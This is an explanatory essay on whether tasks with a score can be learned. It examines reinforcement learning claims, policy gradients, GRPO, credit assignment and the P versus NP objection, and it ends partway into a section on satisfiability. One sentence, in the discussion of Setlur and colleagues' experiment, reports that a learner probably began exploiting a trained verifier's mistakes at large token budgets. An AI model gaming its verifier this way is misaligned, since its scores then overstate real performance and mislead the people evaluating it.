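# Whether anything that can be scored can be learned: the gap between checking a result and finding one

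## The claim that whatever can be scored can be learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by attempting it many times and receiving a numerical score for each attempt. Programs trained this way have matched or beaten strong human players at backgammon, chess and Go, and AI companies now use the method to train language models in mathematics and programming. This record has led to the general claim that a machine can learn to do any task well once the task has a score.

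The usual objection is that checking a result can be far easier than producing one. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to fill in. Some problems whose solutions are quick to check may have no fast method of solving them, and whether any such problems exist is the P versus NP question in computer science. People who make the claim mean several different things by it, and whether the objection applies depends on which one they mean.

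### A small game

A video game might place a figure in a room of ten squares by ten, with a few walls and a door. The figure can move up, down, left or right. A clock starts at 50 and drops by one with every move. If the figure reaches the door before the clock runs out, the player's score is the number left on the clock. Otherwise the score is zero.

A *trial* is one complete attempt, from the starting square until the figure reaches the door or time runs out. The *score* is the number at the end of the trial. It is useful because someone who doesn't know the way through the room can still work out the score from the figure's final position and the time on the clock. The *verifier* is the part of the game program that checks the position and the clock. The *reward* is the score as the learning algorithm receives it, either all at once at the end of the trial or in parts after each move.

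The *policy* is the rule that picks the next move from what is on the screen. At the start it may be no better than choosing moves at random. Reinforcement learning runs trials and adjusts the policy so that moves that led to higher reward become more likely. The same terms apply to a robot that stacks boxes, which repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Tasks of this kind are called perception-action tasks.

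Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, describe the general case with two functions, one for the agent and one for the environment. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else, including a robot's own body. At time t, the agent has a history Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ of everything it has observed and done, and it picks its next action by a rule Aₜ = α(Hₜ). The environment then returns a new observation Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ stands for chance. The agent also receives a reward Rₜ, a single number, at each step and aims to make some total of these numbers as large as possible. The total can be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, a sum in which later rewards count for less, or an average per step. In the room game, α is the policy, ε is the game program, and Rₜ can stay at zero until the figure reaches the door.

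### From a forum comment to a "law"

An early and casual version of the claim appears in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion that Katja Grace (2014) opened in September 2014. The group was reading the pages on artificial intelligence and brain emulation in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far outperform people. One participant remarked that many real-world activities could be turned into games with a score. The same person wondered what deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) could do if engineers joined them to robots with better vision and hands than existed then, and asked whether such a system would first need an accurate simulation of the world. That last question was a shrewd one because a warehouse, unlike a game, does not come with its own simulator.

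Silver, Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all at DeepMind, gave the idea its best-known academic form seven years later. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. They think a reward of one point for every round pebble collected would work as well, because an agent that pursued it far enough would end up learning about tides, quarrying and how to persuade people to help. Their real example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, whose reward was zero until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate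 objectives, but AlphaZero learned all of them from wins and losses.

Silver and colleagues claim that an agent given almost any simple reward in a rich enough world will develop abilities that nobody asked for, because high reward requires them. This is much stronger than the claim that a designer can write a reward for any behaviour, which they accept in principle. They separately conjecture that powerful *learning* agents in complex environments will develop such abilities in practice. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they grant that one can build artificial environments in which learning fails.

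By 2025 the emphasis had moved to where scores come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that the earlier successes, from backgammon to StarCraft II, did not carry over from simulations with one precise reward to a world of many vague ones. They propose using grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action, instead of the common practice of asking an expert beforehand whether the action looks good. A fitness assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. They argue that such quantities are plentiful, and that a neural network could combine them into one reward suited to the user's goal. The user's reports of satisfaction could correct the combination over time.

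Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, another version of the claim from 2025, starts from tasks that are easier to check than to do. His examples include sudoku and Instagram's website, which took a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can see is working. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A new diet is harder to check than to invent, since anyone can make one up in a sentence but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. An answer key or a good set of test cases, prepared in advance, lets a checker get through mathematics or programming exercises very quickly.

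Wei then states his verifier's law in two ways. The graded wording is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The categorical wording is that all tasks which are "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
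3. Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: solutions to a single problem come in degrees, so that a checker can rank them.

He reasons that a verifier amounts to an environment for reinforcement learning, and that when the five properties hold, a neural network can make many small corrections, each containing a lot of information. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks in a clever way. One such problem he mentions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. He expects any solvable problem with all five properties to be solved within the next few years.

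Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reached much the same view from the history of computing. He argues that the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job in the 1980s was whether it could be specified as a fixed procedure, and that now it is whether the result can be verified. The passage that Willison (2025) reproduced lists three conditions: a system must be able to start a fresh attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Karpathy uses this to explain why language models have progressed quickly in mathematics and code but more slowly where the work needs strategy, context or common sense. On tasks without a verifier, models have to rely on imitation or on skill that happens to carry over from other tasks.

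### Four things the claim could mean

These authors would all agree with the sentence "whatever can be scored can be learned", but they would disagree about what it commits them to. It helps to name the possible commitments.

The *existence* claim is that some behaviour gets the highest score. This is certain in the room game, because there are only finitely many ways to spend 50 moves. It can fail when there are infinitely many options (a contest to name the biggest number has no best entry). Hardly anyone would dispute the claim for practical tasks, but it doesn't help us find the behaviour.

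*Unlimited trials.* Some procedure would find the best behaviour if it could run for an unlimited time. In the room game, the procedure is to play every sequence of 50 moves and keep the best one. There are 4⁵⁰ sequences, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a computer that played a million trials a second would need roughly forty million billion years. Chance complicates this only a little, since the computer can try each policy many times and average the scores. But the procedure must be able to restart the game. If the figure could fall into a pit and the game never began again, one bad move would end the learning, however much time was left.

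*Feasible cost* means that some procedure would find the best behaviour, or something close to it, with an amount of time and computing that somebody could pay for. The room game has such a procedure. The room has 100 squares and four moves from each, so there are only 400 facts to learn about where a move leads. A program that keeps a map and tests at least one new move in every trial will complete the map in at most 400 trials, and can then read the shortest route off it. The score is the same as before. The number of trials fell from 10³⁰ to 400 because the room has a structure that fits on a small map and the program used it. The P versus NP objection concerns whether tasks with a score generally have such a structure. It has no bearing on existence or on unlimited trials.

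The claim may mean that today's algorithms, on today's computers, find a high-scoring result whenever a task can be scored. This has to be tested task by task, and the answer changes from year to year.

Even if enough trials can produce human intelligence, running them may not be feasible. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and on that view evolution has already produced human intelligence by maximizing a reward. Grace, drawing on Bostrom, concludes more cautiously that evolution proves human-level intelligence is possible but leaves it unclear how much effort it takes. Bostrom had estimated that re-running evolution on computers would take 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is a year's work for a machine that does one arithmetic operation per second. In the comments under Grace's post, Paul Christiano reckoned that $500 billion would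 buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years. That is ten to twenty orders of magnitude too few, and he thought 35 years of better hardware might close the gap by five. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's figure covered only the simulated neurons. It left out the computation needed to work out each creature's fitness, which is the score in this case, and Bostrom himself had described that as typically the most computationally demanding part.

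The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* requires only that high-scoring behaviour exists and that, in a rich world, the highest-scoring behaviour would look intelligent. Silver and colleagues count an agent as good if it gets high reward by any algorithm, including ones nobody has discovered yet. Their conjecture about learning agents requires that agents can find such behaviour with feasible resources, and they support it with examples but no general argument. A set of McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, ends with the question of whether anyone can maximise reward efficiently. The only answer on the last slide is that this is the challenge for researchers in the field.

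Silver and Sutton go further and come close to a claim about present methods. They believe that today's technology, with the right choice of algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Karpathy writes in the present tense as well. His conditions partly account for the computation required, since the environment has to allow a lot of attempts, but "a lot" may not be enough. A million trials a second is a lot, but far too few to search 4⁵⁰ sequences. Wei's claim requires the computation to be feasible, and because he expects results within a few years, it must be feasible with something near present technology. The forum participant of 2014 asserted only that scores are easy to come by, and otherwise asked questions.

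### Objections to "Reward is enough"

Much of the published criticism of the 2021 paper concerns whether a single number can express what people want. Silver and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They wrote that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover special cases such as learning with several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct response, contests both points.

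To illustrate the dispute, suppose a kitchen robot has three ways of working, each rated from 0 to 10 for cleanliness and for care with the crockery. One way gets (10, 0), another gets (0, 10), and a compromise gets (4, 4). With a weight w on cleanliness and 1 − w on crockery, the two extreme ways score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The compromise always scores 4, so no choice of weights will lead the robot to choose it, though many owners would. If the robot's score is instead the smaller of its two ratings at the end of the day, the compromise scores 4 and the extremes score 0. In this example, the problem is the weighted sum, and a single number can still work if somebody finds the right formula before training starts.

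The nearest thing to a reply came from work on the reward hypothesis, an older and different idea of Sutton's that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains what those conditions exclude. A goal cannot be written as a reward if it includes values with no common scale, or outcomes that are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A person who refuses to weigh any amount of cleanliness against an injury seems to have such a goal. The conditions limit which goals can be scored, but they do not count against the claim that a machine can learn a task once it has a score.

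*Reward is not enough* (2022) makes the more sweeping argument that reward maximisation doesn't explain the intelligence we observe, isn't a useful way to think about it, and has succeeded only in a limited class of applications. The last claim does bear on learning, but testing it requires looking at the applications.

Samuel Allen Alexander's criticism in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* comes closer to the question of learning. He reads Silver and colleagues as arguing by induction that because reward is enough for perception, language, social intelligence and a few other abilities, it is enough for all abilities. He compares this to inferring from a run of successful experiments that the universe is exactly Newtonian. Then he proposes an ability missing from the list, that of designing reinforcement learning agents. If such agents can learn chess, they should also be able to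 design agents that learn chess, then agents that design agents that learn chess, and so on. Because this sequence never ends, checking abilities one at a time cannot complete the proof.

This seems right as a point about proof, but Silver and colleagues offered a conjecture, and demanding an endless regress of a conjecture is asking too much. Alexander's attempt to set up the training is more interesting. If an agent is rewarded for every agent it designs, it will produce simple ones as fast as it can. Preventing this requires a measure of how good each designed agent is, so he runs into the lack of a good score before learning becomes an issue.

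### What "possible to solve" can mean

Wei's categorical wording covers only tasks that are possible to solve. If this means possible for an AI to solve, the law is close to true by definition, since it amounts to the claim that AI will solve whatever AI can solve. No failure could count against it, because a defender could always reply that the unsolved task must have been impossible.

If the law requires only that a solution exist, it is far too strong. A login page can check a guess at a forgotten password of thirty random characters in a fraction of a second, yet nobody expects a machine to learn to find the password. Wei's fifth property excludes this example, because all wrong passwords are equally wrong and so can't be ranked.

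But Wei also loosens that property. He notes that most benchmarks lack it, because an answer is either correct or not, and suggests averaging over many examples to get a continuous reward. This works for a large set of problems, where a system that solves 31 out of 100 is a little better than one that solves 30. But when the task is a single unsolved problem, a thousand failures still average to zero. Wei has such problems in mind when he turns to scientific discovery, where the problem one trains on is also the one that matters. In those cases the fifth property has to hold in its strict form, with some failed attempts measurably better than others.

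The hexagon problem does have that property, since a smaller outer hexagon is a better answer. The difficulty is proving that an answer is the smallest possible. A checker can quickly confirm that eleven hexagons fit inside a given one and measure its size, but it cannot so easily confirm that no smaller hexagon would do. A system can therefore keep beating the record without anyone knowing whether the problem is solved. "Solved" is better defined as reaching a target fixed beforehand, such as an outer hexagon below a stated size.

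Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of those proposed. This is weaker than it looks because, as he says, a benchmark that was hard to verify would have struggled to become popular, so the sample has almost none to compare with the easy ones. Benchmarks with an answer key also tend to consist of questions that someone has already answered. The record therefore fits the graded wording quite well, but it is little evidence of what happens with problems that nobody has solved.

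An intermediate reading of Wei's prediction can be tested. On this reading, "possible to solve" means that we have grounds, independent of any AI, for believing that a solution exists and is short enough to write down and check. For a competition puzzle, the grounds are the setter's own answer, kept out of the training data. For an open problem, they might be a proof that a certain object exists which gives no method for constructing it. Somebody could list such problems, make sure that each has the five properties in their strict form, set a target and a date, and count how many are solved. If researchers put serious effort and computing into a problem on the list and it remained unsolved after the few years Wei allows, that would count against his prediction, and his defenders could not dismiss the failure by saying that no solution existed.

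## How a score is turned into a learning algorithm

Playing every sequence of moves in the room game and keeping the one that scores highest is an example of blind search, the simplest way to use a score. It works on any task with a finite number of behaviours and a reliable score, so its only limitation is the number of trials it needs. Learning algorithms are designed to do the same with fewer trials.

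### A lock with twenty steps

If a lock opens after a correct sequence of 20 button presses, with four buttons to choose from at each press, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. The score might be 1 for the correct sequence and 0 for any other. A computer that simulates the lock a million times a second can try every sequence in about 13 days. A robot that presses real buttons and tries one sequence a minute would need about two million years.

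Now suppose the score is the number of correct presses before the first mistake. A searcher finds the first button in at most four trials, keeps it, finds the second in at most four more, and has the whole sequence after at most 80 trials. The maximum number of trials is now the sum of the choices at each step instead of their product, so even the slow robot finishes within an hour and twenty minutes.

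A reward that is zero for nearly all attempts is a *sparse reward*, and one that also gives credit for partial progress is a *dense reward*. Both versions of the lock have the same solution, and checking an attempt is instant in both, so ease of checking can't explain why the dense version takes 80 trials and the sparse one takes a trillion. Dense rewards are harder to create. Whoever programs the score must already know the combination to count the correct presses, and nobody knows the solution to an unsolved problem.

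Locks like this are a standard hard case in the theory of reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes one with two buttons and H steps, where pressing at random takes on the order of 2ᴴ trials. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "diabolical" lock on which random presses earn the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

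These figures are for a learner that gets nothing useful from a trial except its score, but learners often see more. In an example from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), a diver can reach a chest only by moving right N times in a row, and at each place one of two buttons means left and the other right. Random presses succeed with probability (1/2)ᴺ. A diver who remembers what each button did at each place needs (N+1)/2 trials on average. For N = 20, that is about ten trials instead of a million, although the reward is just as sparse. The diver's memory serves the same purpose as the map in the room game. However, the paper notes that this procedure does not extend to other problems.

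### The policy gradient

In blind search a failed trial rules out one sequence and has no bearing on the others. Most learning algorithms instead keep a policy with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and change them a little after each batch of trials. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that all such methods try to raise, the average reward:

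J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, τ for one complete trial, p(τ) for the probability of that trial under the current policy, and R(τ) for its reward. The sum runs over all possible trials. The aim is to find the gradient ∇J of J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward fastest.

1. Changing the parameters changes how likely each trial is but not what reward it gets. So ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ).
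2. This sum still covers every possible trial, which makes it as expensive as blind search. A rule of calculus, ∇p = p ∇log p, turns it into an average over the trials that the policy actually produces: ∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)], where E means "the average of". A learner can estimate an average from a sample.
3. The probability of a trial is a product. It multiplies the probability that the policy chose each action by the probability that the environment responded as it did. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain θ. What remains is ∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)], where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ.

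The resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It runs some trials and, after each one, makes the actions taken more likely in proportion to the reward. The last formula does not depend on how the environment works or how the verifier arrives at the score, so the same algorithm runs unchanged on a game, a robot or a mathematics exercise. This is the technical basis for the idea that a machine can learn anything that can be scored.

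The method can run without making much progress. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it learns a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change improves. For a single press of the lock, learning is easy. If the policy uses a softmax over one adjustable preference per button and starts with a probability of ¼ for each, the slope of the average reward with respect to the correct button's preference is ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19, and the policy improves quickly. When all 20 presses must be right to score anything, the slope for each correct button is only ¾ × 4⁻²⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³. For practical purposes the gradient is then zero, even for a learner that can compute it exactly.

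If a learner estimates the gradient from trials, its estimate is exactly zero until a trial opens the lock. Until then it presses buttons at random. Because random sequences can repeat, it needs 1.1 trillion trials on average, about twice as many as working through a list of all the sequences. When the reward is sparse enough, the policy gradient is therefore slower than working through a list up to the first success, and helps only after that.

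Even when rewards vary, the estimate is noisy. If every trial earns between 90 and 100 points, REINFORCE makes every action it tries more likely, good or bad, and the differences emerge only after many trials. The usual solution is to subtract a baseline from the reward. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and the updates from a constant reward therefore cancel out on average. A good baseline is the average reward the policy gets from the same situation. An action's *advantage* is the reward it leads to minus this average.

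### Comparing an answer with its neighbours

To know the average from every situation, a learner usually trains a second network, the critic, which predicts it. For a large language model this takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

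Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets this same number. The full method adds terms that keep each update small and the model close to its starting point.

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, and answers score 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. With four correct answers, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare.

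When the reward comes in degrees, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. If four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.51, the advantages are again +1 and −1, so a difference that may be noise changes the model as much as the difference between right and wrong.

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a seven-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. The model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The rewards came from a trained network, not an exact check of the answer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the core of GRPO is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline. GRPO therefore has the same weakness as REINFORCE on tasks where no answer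 succeeds.

### Groups that teach nothing

When all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero because no reward differs from the group's average. In a group of eight answers, if each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸ and all eight succeed with probability p⁸.

| Success rate on the question | All eight fail | All eight succeed |
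|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | practically never |
| 1% | 92.3% | practically never |
| 10% | 43.0% | practically never |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | practically never | 43.0% |
| 99% | practically never | 92.3% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success and provide no learning signal. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all successes or all failures. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives the same preference for middling difficulty from the size of the gradient, which is largest at 50%, where the variance p(1 − p) peaks. Mishra and colleagues see this as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. That description is generous, because the training leaves out questions beyond that edge.

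The success rate in the table is for a single question. An average over many questions can mislead. A model that always solves one question out of a hundred and never solves the other 99 also averages 1%, but within each of its groups, the attempts either all succeed or all fail.

Groups with identical rewards, which give no gradient, are common in practice. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no gradient at the worst point of training. It also derives a success rate below which most groups give no gradient, which is about 8% for groups of eight. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which trains models to operate phone screens, found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training. They tended to become more frequent because the model grew consistently right on some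 tasks and consistently wrong on others.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempts and the model's relative performance. This fits the idea that such problems waste training, but a weaker model will also fail every attempt on more problems, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the lower performance comes from the missing training signal.

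*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives an example of different failures receiving the same score of zero. A model with access to a program interpreter made eight attempts at one problem, and all eight failed. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running the interpreter, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, but their algorithm tracked the wrong quantities. A tutor would give different advice for each kind of failure, but GRPO makes no change to the model because all eight rewards are zero. Several newer methods, some of them listed in *EP-GRPO* (2026), discard and resample groups whose rewards are all the same, or build a signal from something other than the reward.

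Training can also reduce the variety it depends on. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO gradually removed unlikely but useful words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Performance levelled off and then collapsed. Rewarding randomness in general hastened the collapse because it also encouraged irrelevant words. Protecting only the unlikely words that were still plausible under the model kept training stable for about 3,000 steps and raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 60.17%, 2.66 points above earlier methods.

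### Credit assignment

In a successful trial, some actions helped, some made no difference, and some were mistakes that later actions repaired. Working out which were which is the problem of *credit assignment*. GRPO does not attempt this within an answer. If one clever step leads to the right result, the opening pleasantries get as much credit as that step. The credit given to useless words should average out, because they appear in failures as well as successes, but only over many trials.

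A simple model shows how the number of trials needed for learning grows with the length of the task. Suppose a trial consists of T choices, each of which adds 0 or 1 to the final score with equal chance. Getting one particular choice right raises the score by 1, but the other choices make the score vary by about 5 points (one standard deviation) when T is 100, and by about 50 when T is 10,000. The number of trials needed to detect the one-point effect through this variation grows in proportion to T. A task a hundred times longer therefore needs about a hundred times as many trials, and each trial takes a hundred times as long.

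According to Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a language model uses about 500 tokens on an easy mathematics problem and can use more than 30,000 on a hard competition problem. Models that act as agents, using tools over many turns, routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more. In one set-up for repairing software, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per trial. If such a trial fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

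One partial remedy is to leave out rewards that came before an action when judging it, since the action cannot have affected them. Shen and colleagues prove that this changes only the noise, not the average update. Their proof also qualifies a criticism by Mishra and colleagues, who say that GRPO becomes increasingly biased in tasks with a reward at each turn because it counts past rewards and compares every turn with the average from the starting point. The estimate of each action's advantage is biased, but the error depends only on what happened before the action, so by the same proof it adds noise without changing the average update.

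A critic can also learn to predict the final score from each square in the room game. If the figure moves from a square with a predicted score of 20 to one with a predicted score of 26, the learner can credit the move with 6 points before the figure reaches the door. The general formula for this credit is δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward for the move, V(s) and V(s′) are the predictions before and after it, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On average, δ equals the advantage if the predictions are exact, but errors in the predictions make the credit wrong too. Many methods therefore blend the critic's predictions with the rewards that actually followed, which reduces noise but introduces some error. For the all-or-nothing lock, a critic learns to predict zero everywhere until somebody opens the lock.

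Another option is to score the intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a network that rated each step of the reasoning, and the resulting model did better than one trained on ratings of the complete answer. Step ratings are less trustworthy than a check of the final result. DeepSeek's researchers point out that about 20% of the step ratings are wrong even in a carefully annotated public collection.

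The cleanest way to measure what an action contributed is to return to the moment just before it, take a different action, and compare the outcomes. Zhang sets out the conditions under which this gives an unbiased answer. The main one is that the learner can restore the whole situation, including the parts it cannot see. A game with a save function allows this, but a live website usually doesn't.

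Records of past trials are no substitute. Imagine a system that presses button A when a hidden switch is up and button B when it is down, and always succeeds. Its records would be the same whether A always works and B works only when the switch is down, or B always works and A works only when the switch is up. But A is the better button in the first case and the worse one in the second. In Zhang's version of this example, no amount of such data would be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

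### Why a score can teach more than examples

A machine can avoid some of these difficulties by imitating good examples. One example of the lock's combination can replace a trillion trials. Developers of the strongest language models still use reinforcement learning after imitation, and two lines of research try to explain what it adds.

Language models can be trained on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual method has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, for example, a person would prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the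 language model to write answers with a high r. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a one-stage method that fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines why a two-stage method, which trains a reward model first, can work better than training the language model directly on the comparisons. The reward model is made from those comparisons, so it can't contain more information than they do. The two methods provably produce the same policy if the reward model and the language model can express exactly the same range of preferences and both stages find their exact optimum. In experiments, though, the two-stage method did better. The researchers trained models to summarise texts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge the results against summaries written by people. With the same human data, a model with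 1.4 billion parameters was preferred 49.7% of the time after direct training and 56.1% after the same number of training steps on its own new summaries, ranked by a reward model.

Their explanation is that a verifier is often simpler than a policy that satisfies it. The rules for a finished sudoku fit in one sentence, and someone could guess them from a handful of grids marked right or wrong. A method for solving sudokus takes longer to describe. If a learner first looks for a simple verifier that fits the data and then for a policy that scores best on it, it only has to consider policies that score best on some simple verifier. It then has fewer candidates to tell apart, so it needs less data.

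The argument assumes that the verifier is simpler than the policy, and that the network can learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, which deep networks often seem to do. The theorem also assumes that the reinforcement learning stage finds the optimal policy for whichever verifier it is given. Under that condition, the two-stage method is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data while considering only policies that are optimal for some simple verifier. The theorem does not prove that this restriction improves results, and it does not address how much computation is needed to find the optimal policy. The advantage of the two-stage method is that it needs less data. For a game or a lock, the score is already given, so no data is needed to learn it, and all the remaining work is in finding the optimal policy, which the theorem assumes reinforcement learning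 can do.

The researchers tested the explanation by removing the difference in complexity. When summaries were only two words long and took hardly any planning to write, the two-stage method's advantage shrank to about one percentage point (23.2% against 21.9%). In another test, the score counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A perfect verifier would then have to contain the reference summaries, and anyone who had those could copy them. In this test the advantage disappeared, with scores of 0.352 for the two-stage method and 0.354 for the direct one. Both results fit the prediction, but they come from one kind of task and fairly small models, and two-word summaries differ from longer ones in other ways besides being easier to write.

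In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of using n examples to train a language model that may use up to H tokens per problem. An imitator gets n correct solutions from an expert, while a learner with a verifier gets n of the model's own attempts, each with a score, but none of the expert's solutions. The score is zero for every token until the solution appears and one for every token after that, so faster solutions get higher total scores. The comparison does not assume that verifying is easier to learn than solving.

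With n examples and a budget of H tokens, any imitator falls short of the expert in the worst case by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. A simple method with a verifier falls short of the best comparable expert by at most about H/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If n grows in proportion to H, the imitator's shortfall grows like √H, while the verifier method's stays roughly constant. This happens because correct solutions vary widely in length and style. An imitator is trained to reproduce all of this variety, including the detours, whereas a score shows which solutions were quick.

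This result depends on two properties of the starting model. It must be *heterogeneous*, meaning that its attempts at the same problem earn widely varying rewards, and *anti-concentrated*, meaning that a fair share of its attempts beat its own average by a clear margin. The expert must also not be too different from the starting model. The worst case for imitation establishes only that some hard instance exists, so an imitator may do much better on other problems.

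Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task in which a model had to produce a hidden run of five tokens somewhere in its output. Reinforcement learning made better use of extra data and extra tokens than imitation did. When they made the starting model's attempts very uniform, imitation did better, mainly because the trained verifier had become less accurate. At large token budgets, the learner probably also began to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

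Anti-concentration is easy to meet for a model that already solves a problem now and then, but a beginner pressing at random on the 20-step lock falls far short of it. The bound on the shortfall contains the factor 1/c, where c is the share of attempts that clearly beat the average. For random presses c is 4⁻²⁰, which multiplies the bound by about 1.1 trillion, the number of possible sequences in a blind search.

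## The P versus NP objection

A lock that shows how many presses are correct is far easier to open than one that shows only whether the whole combination is right. But complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, gives strong reasons to doubt that enough partial credit makes every task practical to learn. Its standard hard problem has a score that is quick to compute and gives partial credit to nearly every attempt.

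### Satisfiability, P and NP

A formula in the *satisfiability problem*, or SAT, has variables that can each be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true, so this one fails only when a is false, b is true and c is false. Satisfying the formula means finding values that make every clause hold. Anyone can test proposed values by checking each clause, but with 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations to try.

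Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given a proposed solution. One problem in NP is deciding whether a formula has satisfying values. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can work out the answer in polynomial time without using the proposed solution. Nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

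A *reduction* translates one problem into another, so that a fast method for the new problem also solves the old one. Sudoku, for example, reduces to a formula with 729 variables, one for each statement of the form "the cell in row r and column c contains the digit d". Some clauses require every cell to contain a digit, others forbid the same digit twice in a row, column or box, and each printed digit becomes a clause. Any values that satisfy the formula give a solved grid.

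The Cook–Levin theorem of the early 1970s states that every problem in NP reduces to SAT in polynomial time. Trevisan (2010) points out in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that the known proof is a single mechanical procedure. It takes a program that checks solutions, a limit on that program's running time, and the problem to solve, and it produces a formula that can be satisfied exactly when some solution would pass the check. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete even if every clause contains exactly three different variables, so a polynomial-time method for that case would mean that P equals NP.

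### The objection as an argument

A formula can be turned into a simple game. The screen shows a switch for each variable and a lamp for each clause, and each lamp is lit when its clause is true. The player flips switches, and the score is the number of lit lamps.

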